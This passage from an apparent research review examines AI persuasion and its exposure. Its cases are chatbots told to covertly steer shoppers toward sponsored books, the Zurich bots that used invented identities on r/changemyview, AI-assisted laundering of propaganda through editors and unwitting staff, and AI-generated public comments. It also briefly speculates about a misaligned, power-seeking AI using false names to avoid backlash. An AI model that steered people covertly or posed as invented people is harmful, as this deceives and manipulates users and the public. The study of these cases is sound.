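It is less clear that concealment made the persuasion harder to detect relative to how much it changed choices. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection accuracy by 14.3 points. The concealing chatbot raised them by 13.8 and 5.9 points, about 40% as much in both cases. These ratios are imprecise, but they suggest that the concealing chatbot avoided detection mostly by persuading less.

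That could still be worth it to an operator who has a lot to lose from being caught. The share of people who noticed bias in the concealing chatbot (14.6%) was not significantly higher than the share who noticed it in the search engine or the neutral chatbot, so a single complaint would be easy to dismiss. But the books that complainers marked were sponsored 68.0% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An investigator who collected a few dozen complaints could probably work out which books the chatbot was promoting.

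How much persuasive power a chatbot loses by hiding its steering depends on the model and the prompt. When the chatbots were told to conceal their steering, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, although the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A more capable model might lose less persuasive power by staying hidden. For the models in this experiment, a test in which the chatbot did not have to hide its steering would have greatly overstated how well it could steer shoppers secretly.

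### The choice between the book and a dollar

Participants next chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Participants whom a chatbot had persuaded to choose a book apparently valued it about as much as the others valued theirs.

The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books, and offered the same choice again. This second choice determined what participants would get. The share keeping the book fell by 5.0 to 5.2 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search.

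Those percentages include everyone who had already taken the dollar and so had no book to give up. The share of keepers who changed their minds is a better measure of reversal, and readers can calculate it from the counts in the paper's supplement.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Then took the dollar | Switched from dollar to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 | 10 (7.5%) | 5 |
| Neutral chatbot | 122 | 14 (11.5%) | 1 |
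| Persuading chatbot | 152 | 26 (17.1%) | 5 |
| Labelled chatbot | 155 | 23 (14.8%) | 3 |
| Concealing chatbot | 154 | 24 (15.6%) | 3 |

Across the three persuasion conditions, 73 of 461 keepers (15.8%) gave up their book. Some might have done so without learning about the chatbot, since 7.5% of keepers in the search condition also switched. If that is the rate at which people change their answer anyway, learning about the chatbot's persuasion made about 8% of keepers give up their book, with a range of roughly 3% to 14%. This estimate is rough because keepers were not a random group and some people in the search condition may have objected to the hidden ranking.

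The test was quite sensitive to small losses of enthusiasm. In pilot tests, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2, so most people who kept their book probably valued it at between $1 and $2. If they had come to value it a dollar less, nearly all of them would have switched to the cash.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the fall to reactance, but they did not measure anger or counterarguing after the reveal. Participants in the labelled condition already knew which books were sponsored, yet they gave them up about as often as the others did. Perhaps they reacted to learning how hard the chatbot had been told to push, or to hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation.

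### Whether people gave up sponsored books more often

If people switched because the chatbot had steered them, those who had picked a sponsored book should have switched more often than those who had picked another book. The paper does not report switches separately for sponsored and other books, so nobody can check this until the researchers release their data.

The published numbers give a rough minimum for the share of people who stayed with a sponsored book. If people who picked sponsored books were as likely to keep them at first as everyone else in their condition, about 242 of the 461 people in the persuasion conditions who initially kept their book had a sponsored one. Even if all 73 people who switched came from this group, about 70% of the group would have stayed with the chatbot's choice. The true share could be lower if people liked sponsored books less from the start, but people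 kept their books no less often in the conditions where more of them had picked sponsored ones.

Some people may also have given up books the chatbot had not promoted, though the evidence is weak. Far fewer people picked a sponsored book with the concealing chatbot than with the persuading one. If the reveal had affected only people who picked sponsored books, the share of keepers who switched should have fallen from 17.1% with the persuading chatbot to about 11% with the concealing one, but it was 15.6%. So few people switched that this could easily be chance. It would make sense, though, for someone to lose confidence in every description a biased chatbot had written.

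### Why keeping the book may say little about the chatbot's influence

The chatbot influenced which book people picked, but the second choice only let them keep that book or take a dollar. Someone who would have chosen a different novel without the chatbot might still prefer the one she had to a dollar. So the fact that 84% kept their book does not mean that 84% of the chatbot's influence lasted.

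Keeping the book was often reasonable, too. The software chose the sponsored books at random from the closest matches to each request in a catalogue of popular titles. Learning that a book was sponsored gave people reason to distrust the chatbot's praise, but not to think the book was bad. Unlike the debrief in the conspiracy experiments, the reveal did not rebut the chatbot's false claims.

An older experiment without AI did let people choose again from all the options. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life care, with answers already ticked either for treatments that prolong life or for declining them in favour of comfort. Averaged over five treatments, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 16.7 points. The researchers then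 told people about the defaults and gave them a blank form. The gap shrank to 11.0 points, a retained share of about 0.66.

A default can therefore keep much of its influence on people's choices even after they learn about that influence and can freely choose again. But nobody had argued with these participants or lied to them, and they knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had less reason to feel cheated than the book buyers did. Some may also have repeated their first answers to be consistent, which could equally explain why many book buyers kept their books.

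The low stakes in the book experiment could have affected both parts of the result. Few people have strong feelings about which of five unfamiliar novels to read, so participants may have been unusually easy to steer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT did not change what they did, though its role was to advise them, not to push a particular answer. People may also not bother to reverse a decision worth a dollar or two, while someone who learned that a chatbot had steered her into a bad loan would have much more reason to act. Akbulut and colleagues found that the effects of AI manipulation differed between finance, health and public policy, and between countries, so the 16% figure may not apply to other decisions.

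Reversing the decision was also unusually easy. Participants only had to answer one question, and they had not paid for the book or started reading it. A real customer would have to find out about the promotion, ask for a refund and get the shop to agree, but she would then get back the full price, which averaged $7.40 in this catalogue.

Participants made their second choice right after the reveal, so the experiment does not show what people might do later. A customer who reads about the scheme in the news may grow angrier as other customers share their stories, or forget about it within a week. Participants also had no seller to punish with a bad review or by moving to another shop, and they had signed up for studies that might involve deception. They rated their experience before the reveal, so the experiment did not measure backlash against the chatbot.

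When people learn that an AI was steering them, their opinion of its advice can fall further than their willingness to follow it. When *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* revealed the chatbot's aim to people who had received no warnings, their ratings of the advice's accuracy fell by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, while their intention to act on it fell by 0.61. Shoppers might likewise stop trusting a chatbot but keep the book it steered them toward.

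A better test of reversal would show shoppers the same five books again after the reveal, with neutral descriptions, and let them change their choice. Researchers could then compare how often they still picked the sponsored book with how often users of the neutral chatbot did, to find the true share of the chatbot's influence on choices that remained.

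## The secret AI commenters on Reddit and the loss of trust that followed

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Unlike the book buyers, who had signed up for a study and learned the truth within minutes, the forum's users had not signed up and found out weeks or months later.

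On r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

### How the bots wrote their replies

The researchers remained anonymous but circulated a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

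According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions given to the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about their privacy.

Many of the comments were written in the voices of invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that posed as a male victim of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% made a first-person claim to some identity. They used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic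 errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels by hand.

### How many views changed

The researchers launched 34 accounts, but within two weeks 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, according to Ho's (2025) Washington Post article, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The Decoder gives more exact figures of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

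The draft covers 1,061 posts. It leaves out those that later disappeared from the forum and analyses the remaining 478.

| Type of reply | Earned a delta | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2 to 3% |

If every comment is counted, the success rate is 7.7% (137 deltas from 1,783 comments), which is below all three of the draft's figures for AI but still well above the human rate. Shadow bans may partly explain why it is lower than the draft's figures. The archive contains comments from 33 accounts, so at least 20 of them must have been shadow-banned, and other users may never have seen some of their comments.

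The comparison with humans was not randomised either. Anyone can reply on r/changemyview, including people who make little effort. The draft partly addresses this by ranking the bots against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of those users. They did only about one percentage point better than generic replies, so the profiling may not have made them more persuasive.

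A delta is also a loose measure of belief, because it can mean that someone has abandoned an opinion or only adjusted it. In a discussion reproduced in the draft, a user who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to a commenter for raising factors the user had ignored. Users didn't rate their opinions on a scale before and after, so these results can't be compared directly with the shifts of roughly 10 points in the earlier experiments.

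### How the forum found out

During the four-month experiment, no user raised concerns that an AI had written the comments, according to the draft. The shadow bans suggest that the accounts looked suspicious to a person or an automated filter, but 13 of them continued for months. People learned of the deception because the researchers revealed it. Tom Bartlett, who covered the story for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that he didn't think anyone would know otherwise.

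The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, in a post that described the invented identities, listed the accounts and linked to the draft. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the archive of comments, so users could check whether a bot had changed their minds. This was authorship disclosure and a good deal of intent disclosure, but not a corrective debrief, because nobody rebutted the false claims in the comments.

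The post drew around 1,500 comments, and trust was a recurring theme, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told the Washington Post he felt violated. He had left most other social media and valued the forum as a place to talk to humans. But he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

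Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have published the outcome.

The university at first defended the project, calling its insights important and its risks minimal in a reply that the moderators quoted. It also argued that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. By 29 April, three days after the moderators' post, the researchers had decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the university gave the study's leader a formal warning.

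The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

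In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that some users would have to prove they were human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). A policy of 25 March 2026 added a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (PPC Land, 2026, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*). Under this policy, Reddit asks for proof of humanity only in rare cases, when an account shows signs of automation (Engadget, *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*), so a bot that looks as human as the 13 surviving accounts did might never be asked for it.

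### Whether anyone took back a changed view

Reddit could ban the accounts and the university could discipline the study's leader, but neither could reverse the changes of mind among users who had awarded deltas. It is not known whether those users later returned to their earlier opinions. The draft counts deltas at the time people gave them, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied only what the bots wrote. The press reports quote people who were angry about the deception, but none describes a user who returned to an earlier opinion, or anyone asking users whether they had.

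The case is therefore good evidence of backlash, but it doesn't show what happened to people's beliefs. The anger does not imply that the bots' influence disappeared, since most of the Americans who learned that a chatbot had steered them to a book kept it.

The content of the comments gives some idea of which changes of opinion might have survived their exposure. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 64.7% appealed to personal experience and 74.8% to outside sources such as laws or research, so at least 39.5% did both. Suppose a user changed her mind because someone at a domestic violence shelter told her what they had seen there. If she then learned that no such person existed, she would lose her evidence. If she had instead been persuaded by a law cited in the same comment, she could look it up and would still have a reason for her new opinion. The deltas are not broken down by type of argument,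 so it is unclear which kind changed more minds.

The delay before users found out may also have protected the influence, since it gave them between about six weeks and five months to build the new view into the rest of their thinking. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, learning late that a source was unreliable had no detectable effect on belief. However, the Reddit users learned something more damaging, that the speaker had been invented to persuade them.

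Two anonymous readers who commented under Retraction Watch's first article disagreed about whether it should matter that AI wrote the Reddit comments. One wrote that they were willing to change their mind online only because they believed they were talking to a person. The other argued that people were persuaded by the words, and that everyone on the forum was pseudonymous anyway. Each reader was probably right about some of the AI comments.

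### Why being found out costs more trust

An experiment on health messages separately tested the effects of disclosing AI use and of being caught hiding it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. Some participants saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited the posts. Others saw either no mention of AI or an explicit denial that it had been used. A final group saw no mention of AI at first, then read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such posts and choosing not to disclose it.

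Disclosure at the start made the messages less credible by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced learning, which Long and colleagues describe as 17% less information, but that figure seems to be the drop in the odds of answering a question correctly. Such a drop amounts to about a quarter of one question from the average score of 6.32 out of 8.

People who learned of the AI from the news rated the CDC 0.50 points less trustworthy, and less transparent, than people who had known from the start.

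The evidence is less clear on whether early disclosure hurt the CDC's reputation at all. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but later write that early disclosure had no effect on the source. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average over everyone who learned about the AI, early or late. About a third of them would have been in the late group, whose extra loss of 0.50 points would account for nearly all of the 0.18.

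Besides getting the news later than the early groups, the late group learned that the CDC had concealed something, and learned it from a third party. Either difference could explain the extra loss of trust. The late group had also rated the messages and answered the questions before the news arrived, so this experiment, like the Reddit case, doesn't show how discovery affects belief in the message. It shows only how discovery affects trust in the source.

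Even openly disclosing AI use can lower trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust by reducing perceived legitimacy. This happened whether or not people already suspected AI, but the loss was smaller among people who liked AI more.

The penalty also depends on the kind of text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the author of a text, told them how much of it AI had supposedly written or edited, and asked again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability generally fell, and they fell furthest for social and personal writing, such as letters to friends. Readers said the writing now seemed less sincere and the author had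 made less effort. People expect more sincerity from an account of sexual abuse than from any of those texts, which may help explain why the Reddit users were so angry to learn that one had been fabricated.

Someone deciding whether to admit to using AI must therefore weigh a small, certain loss of trust against a larger one that comes only with discovery. The larger loss matters to a health agency, which needs people to trust its next message, but much less to an operator with disposable accounts. The bots on r/changemyview had no reputation outside the forum, and they had already finished posting when Reddit banned them. The lasting damage was to the university and the researchers, because they had come forward. A misaligned AI that posted under false names could avoid most of this backlash, so the prospect of it would do little to deter the AI.

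### Whether honest speakers lose trust too

The loss of trust may also harm people who did nothing wrong. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether users of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Distrust can spread beyond its source. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that general trust in AI fell in both of its groups, but this doesn't show that distrust of AI extends to other people.

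Research on online profiles suggests how this loss of trust could happen. People trust a text less if they think an AI may have written it, particularly where they know that human and AI writing are mixed together. Psychologists call this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Everyone on r/changemyview learned from the moderators' announcement that human and AI comments had been mixed there. In the comments under the Retraction Watch article, one reader had no doubt that the members of a small Reddit group were human. Another advised them to double-check, claiming without evidence that 95% of Reddit was bots.

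Dibia measured this kind of suspicion in book reviews. He collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and used a language model to find those in which the reviewer suspected an AI of writing the book. These made up only 4.4% of the total. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is 13 of 37 reviews. Across the other seven categories it works out to about 3%, with gardening books the highest at 5.7%.

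Some of these readers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, which an honest but dull author could easily attract. Dibia did not establish who had written the books, so the share of false accusations is unknown, but it could be high when readers judge by style alone. He cites six experiments in which people correctly told AI-written self-descriptions from human ones only 50–52% of the time, about chance, although people who write with language models every day can do much better.

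So far, suspicion of ordinary authors looks real but uncommon. Long and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their participants in December 2024 did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, and an explicit denial produced no statistically significant increase in the posts' credibility. People may be quicker to suspect strangers on a forum than a public health agency.

Even when suspicion is rare, it can help liars dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit called the *liar's dividend*. After the Zurich experiment, anyone who wanted to discredit a genuine account of abuse on Reddit could point out that an AI had posted a false one. The book reviews and the CDC experiment don't show how often this tactic would work, because nobody in them was trying to escape an accusation.

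The operator of a manipulative AI could use the same tactic against exposure, by claiming that leaked instructions or chat logs were fabricated. People can withdraw their trust from the AI only if they believe the evidence of what it did. On r/changemyview, the question of whether the evidence was real never arose, because the researchers had confessed.

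## AI propaganda passed through unwitting editors and employees

The Zurich researchers' bots argued with Reddit users directly, so Reddit could silence them by banning their accounts. That is harder when content made by an AI or a covert operator is *laundered*, meaning it passes through real people or institutions who then appear to be its source. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two cases. In one, people in Iran used invented journalists to place articles with real editors. In the other, people in Russia ran a research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

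### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI named the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. Its operators posed as Western journalists under seven false names and pitched articles mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post story, gives the number of outlets as at least 20.

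ChatGPT adapted the English drafts to each outlet's requirements and wrote the emails to editors. The origin of the drafts is less clear. Infobae describes the articles as generated by ChatGPT, while Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes the chatbot as reviewing drafts that the operators gave it. OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they were probably a commercial firm working for a client. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that OpenAI did not establish a link to the Iranian government.

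Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

Invented columnists were published before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* identified at least 19, who together placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications within about a year. Bogus Bylines placed about as many articles over 15 months, in fewer outlets. AI may have made the work cheaper, or possible for people with weaker English, but it did not obviously produce a larger campaign.

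One of the articles shows how the operators got past editors. PeaceVoice, a small progressive organisation in Oregon, sent a column by "Ervin Hoskins" to the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. David Adlerstein of the Star told the Washington Post that he didn't normally run PeaceVoice's columns, because the area is strongly Republican, but he found this one thought-provoking, and it was not a strident attack on President Trump. He saw no need to check who Hoskins was because PeaceVoice had been sending the paper material for years. Tom Hastings, PeaceVoice's founder, had also thought the column was genuine.

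### A research centre with real employees

OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", a false identity the operators used to run the Social Research Center. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* describes how they hired researchers under Clark's name, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

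OpenAI concluded that the employees did not know they were working for a Russian group, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its evidence that the Russians controlled the centre came largely from internal reports that the Russians had written with ChatGPT. The reports discussed salaries and hiring and firing decisions.

OpenAI believes one of the operation's main aims was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and research on India is an odd way to do that. Perhaps the operators wanted a respectable institution they could use later. The news coverage gives no example of an article from the centre that affected a public debate.

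The best-documented effect came from a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish report about it in July 2026, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

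The school's staff believed they were following an official instruction, so the hoax did not need to change their views of Bandera. It also turned a fabrication into a real event. A fact-checker who rang the school could have confirmed that the activity took place, but might still have missed that the organisers had been tricked. This was conversion on a small scale, because the operators no longer needed the school to believe them after the event.

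NPR reports that the Russians used AI to make some fake material but mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* adds that ChatGPT also helped with some forged documents and scripts for audio recordings, and quotes OpenAI as saying that both operations resembled sophisticated ones from before AI. Dark Clark is therefore better evidence about laundering than about how persuasive AI is.

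### What laundering changes

The editor of the Port St. Joe Star, a local paper, chose to run a column by an apparently American writer. Readers who trusted the paper had some reason to trust the column. They saw no sign that an AI or a foreign operator was involved, so they didn't discount it for that reason.

European labelling rules might not have helped her either, because Article 50 exempts text that has human review and editorial responsibility. An editor who accepts an article in good faith appears to supply both, even if he doesn't know an AI wrote it.

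Laundering also shifts the damage of discovery from the operators to the editors. The operators lost a few false names, which they can replace, but the editors had put their own reputations behind the articles. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of the progressive site Daily Kos, told the Washington Post that members of its community already accused each other of being bots for disagreeing. He feared that the operation would make this worse and said that the community's trust was at stake. Users of r/changemyview had the same worry after the Zurich experiment.

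Exposing the AI does not discredit everyone who repeated its message, because they may have had their own reasons for doing so. Someone who passed on an argument because he agreed with it has little reason to disown it when he learns where it came from. After learning of OpenAI's findings, Hastings still described the Hoskins column as a legitimate criticism of the war. He saw nothing especially favourable to Iran in it, but said that if Hoskins sent another article he would insist on a video call first. His reaction is weak evidence that persuasion survived exposure, since he may well have opposed the war before he read the column.

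By contrast, people whose names an operator uses without permission, as in public comments sent in real people's names, never chose to support the message and can simply say so. The International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank that OpenAI linked to Russia in August 2026, used names this way. One scholar listed on its website found out only when Fortune (2026) contacted her.

### How far the messages travelled

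OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Nimmo later became an investigator at OpenAI. The scale sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spreads.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Operations rated at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | A network aimed at Kenya |
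| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A network aimed at Malaysia; Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute |
| 4 | It moves from social media into other media, such as newspapers | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
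| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | – |

Anthropic published its ratings of the Malaysia and Kenya networks in September 2026. AI ran the accounts in both networks, yet they were rated lower than Dark Clark, where AI did less than half of the work. The ratings are only loosely comparable because two companies made them and the operations had different targets.

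Bogus Bylines is a better comparison because the same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments about the war. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. According to CNA, a comment usually got fewer than 100 views, likes or replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. But some of the outlets promoted the articles to their own followers. Two of these outlets, Daily Kos and the London-based Middle East Monitor, have more than three million Facebook followers between them.

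Two years earlier, Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more content but did not solve the main problem of getting it in front of people in a way that seemed credible. The editors unknowingly did that for Bogus Bylines.

OpenAI's scale records where content appears but doesn't estimate how many people read it. An earlier Russian operation reached the low end of Category 4 because regional Argentine news sites ran some of its articles, although most of its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). A follower count is only an upper limit on how many followers saw a post. The Bogus Bylines articles also often drew few comments or reactions on social media, as 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reports.

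Dark Clark's high rating is based on public comments by politicians, not on its use of real employees. The comment described in most detail followed the school hoax, in which the employees had no known part. Staffing was still a difference between Dark Clark and the Burke Institute, which had no comparable research staff. In a sample of 36 of the institute's articles, 34 were copied from real academics, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

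### Reach and persuasion

Neither rating shows that anyone changed their mind. The far-right Polish politician who repeated a hostile message about Bandera's admirers might well have held that view already. OpenAI wrote that the fake drew on historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles as well as adding to them.

Many readers of Bogus Bylines probably needed little persuading too. Middle East Monitor describes itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, and Daily Kos is a progressive site, so much of their audience presumably opposed the war already. Opinion on a war is also much harder to change than opinion on the little-known policies in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

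The Port St. Joe Star is an exception because most of its readers were probably Republicans. The Hoskins column prompted a letter to the editor, which Adlerstein said was unusual for an opinion piece on a national subject. The Washington Post does not say whether the letter writer agreed with the column.

The operators' accounts of their success are unreliable. Both groups used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and OpenAI found that the Iranians had calculated their social media impact in a misleading way. The Russians had ChatGPT search for local events that they could present to their superiors as their own work, whether or not they had played any part in them. Lautman notes that the Russians also claimed credit for a fabricated story about the Argentine president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which researchers had previously linked to a different Russian network.

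OpenAI therefore compared the claims with public sources. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* describes another supposed hoax, in which schools in Ecuador held ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found local news stories that matched this account, along with a denial from the education ministry, but it could not corroborate every claim.

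When operators were searching the news for events to claim, a matching news story is weaker evidence that they caused the event, because they could have read the story and taken credit for it. This leaves some doubt about the Peruvian hoax as well, although OpenAI treats it as the operators' work. The evidence for Bogus Bylines is stronger because the published articles carry the false names.

### What exposure undid

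None of the editors is known to have recognised the fake journalists before OpenAI did. OpenAI could investigate because the operators used its product, and Linvill said the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. Operators running an openly available model on their own computers would not leave the same trail with an AI company.

OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. Hoskins's accounts on X and Instagram also appeared to be suspended. These measures interrupt an operation, but the people behind it can try again with new accounts or another company's model. OpenAI already blocked access to ChatGPT from Iran and Russia, but these operators had used it anyway.

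Only the outlets could remove the articles. On 8 October, NPR found that Middle East Monitor had taken down the false authors' pages, but the posts on Daily Kos were still up. Daily Kos staff do not review posts in its community section before publication, although its rules forbid pretending to be someone else. Both outlets later told the Washington Post that they had removed the articles.

Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 of the articles. Journalists have not reported what happened to most of the others, including the Star's column and an article about Jared Kushner in the LA Progressive, so some may still be online. Removing an article also does nothing for people who have already read it, unless they learn why it was removed. The earliest article appeared 15 months before OpenAI's report, and someone who read it then may remember the argument but not the author's name.

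The editors' other measures were meant to stop future impostors. PeaceVoice's policy against AI-written submissions had not stopped Hoskins, and PeaceVoice tightened it after OpenAI got in touch. Adlerstein said he was considering an explicit AI policy for the Star. Nasim Ahmed of Middle East Monitor told NPR that the outlet was reviewing its submissions process and strengthening its safeguards, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Hastings proposes a video call, which would at least force an operator to produce a convincing person as well as a convincing article.

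Some of Dark Clark's false claims drew rebuttals long before anyone exposed the operation. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators spread a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government knew its own plans, so it could deny the claim without knowing who had made the recording. The Hoskins column, whose main fault was its false author, had no equivalent rebuttal.

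Press reports mention no retraction by the Polish politician. They also quote none of the Social Research Center's employees, so it is unknown whether those employees have stopped working there or even accept OpenAI's account. Exposure gives them a reason to leave, and an operator that depends on unwitting staff, perhaps one day a power-seeking AI, would lose their labour if they left. But they would have no obvious reason to withdraw honest research about India. An organisation may also contest its exposure, as the Burke Institute did when it rejected the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank.

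Russia had allegedly paid real people to carry its messages before, without relying on AI. In September 2024, US prosecutors indicted two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, for secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that news organisations identified as Tenet Media. The company hired well-known American commentators to make videos. According to the indictment, its founders knew the money came from Russia, while two of the commentators were told it came from a wealthy private investor, who did not exist.

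Several commentators said afterwards that they were victims of the scheme and that nobody else had controlled what they said. YouTube removed Tenet's channel and the company closed, but the commentators could still reach the audiences they had built before Tenet hired them. If they had already believed what they were saying, the indictment gave them no reason to change their opinions, only to refuse the money.

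## AI-generated public comments and the decisions they influenced

American regulators usually invite the public to comment before they adopt a rule or grant a permit. The comments can raise facts that officials have missed, and they give elected board members an idea of how many voters object. A campaign that sends comments in the names of people who never agreed to them misleads officials about what the public wants. If officials vote the campaign's way because of those comments, their decision can stay in force after everyone learns where the comments came from.

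### More than 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules favouring electric heaters over gas ones. The rules would have set targets for manufacturers of furnaces and water heaters, with zero-emission models rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

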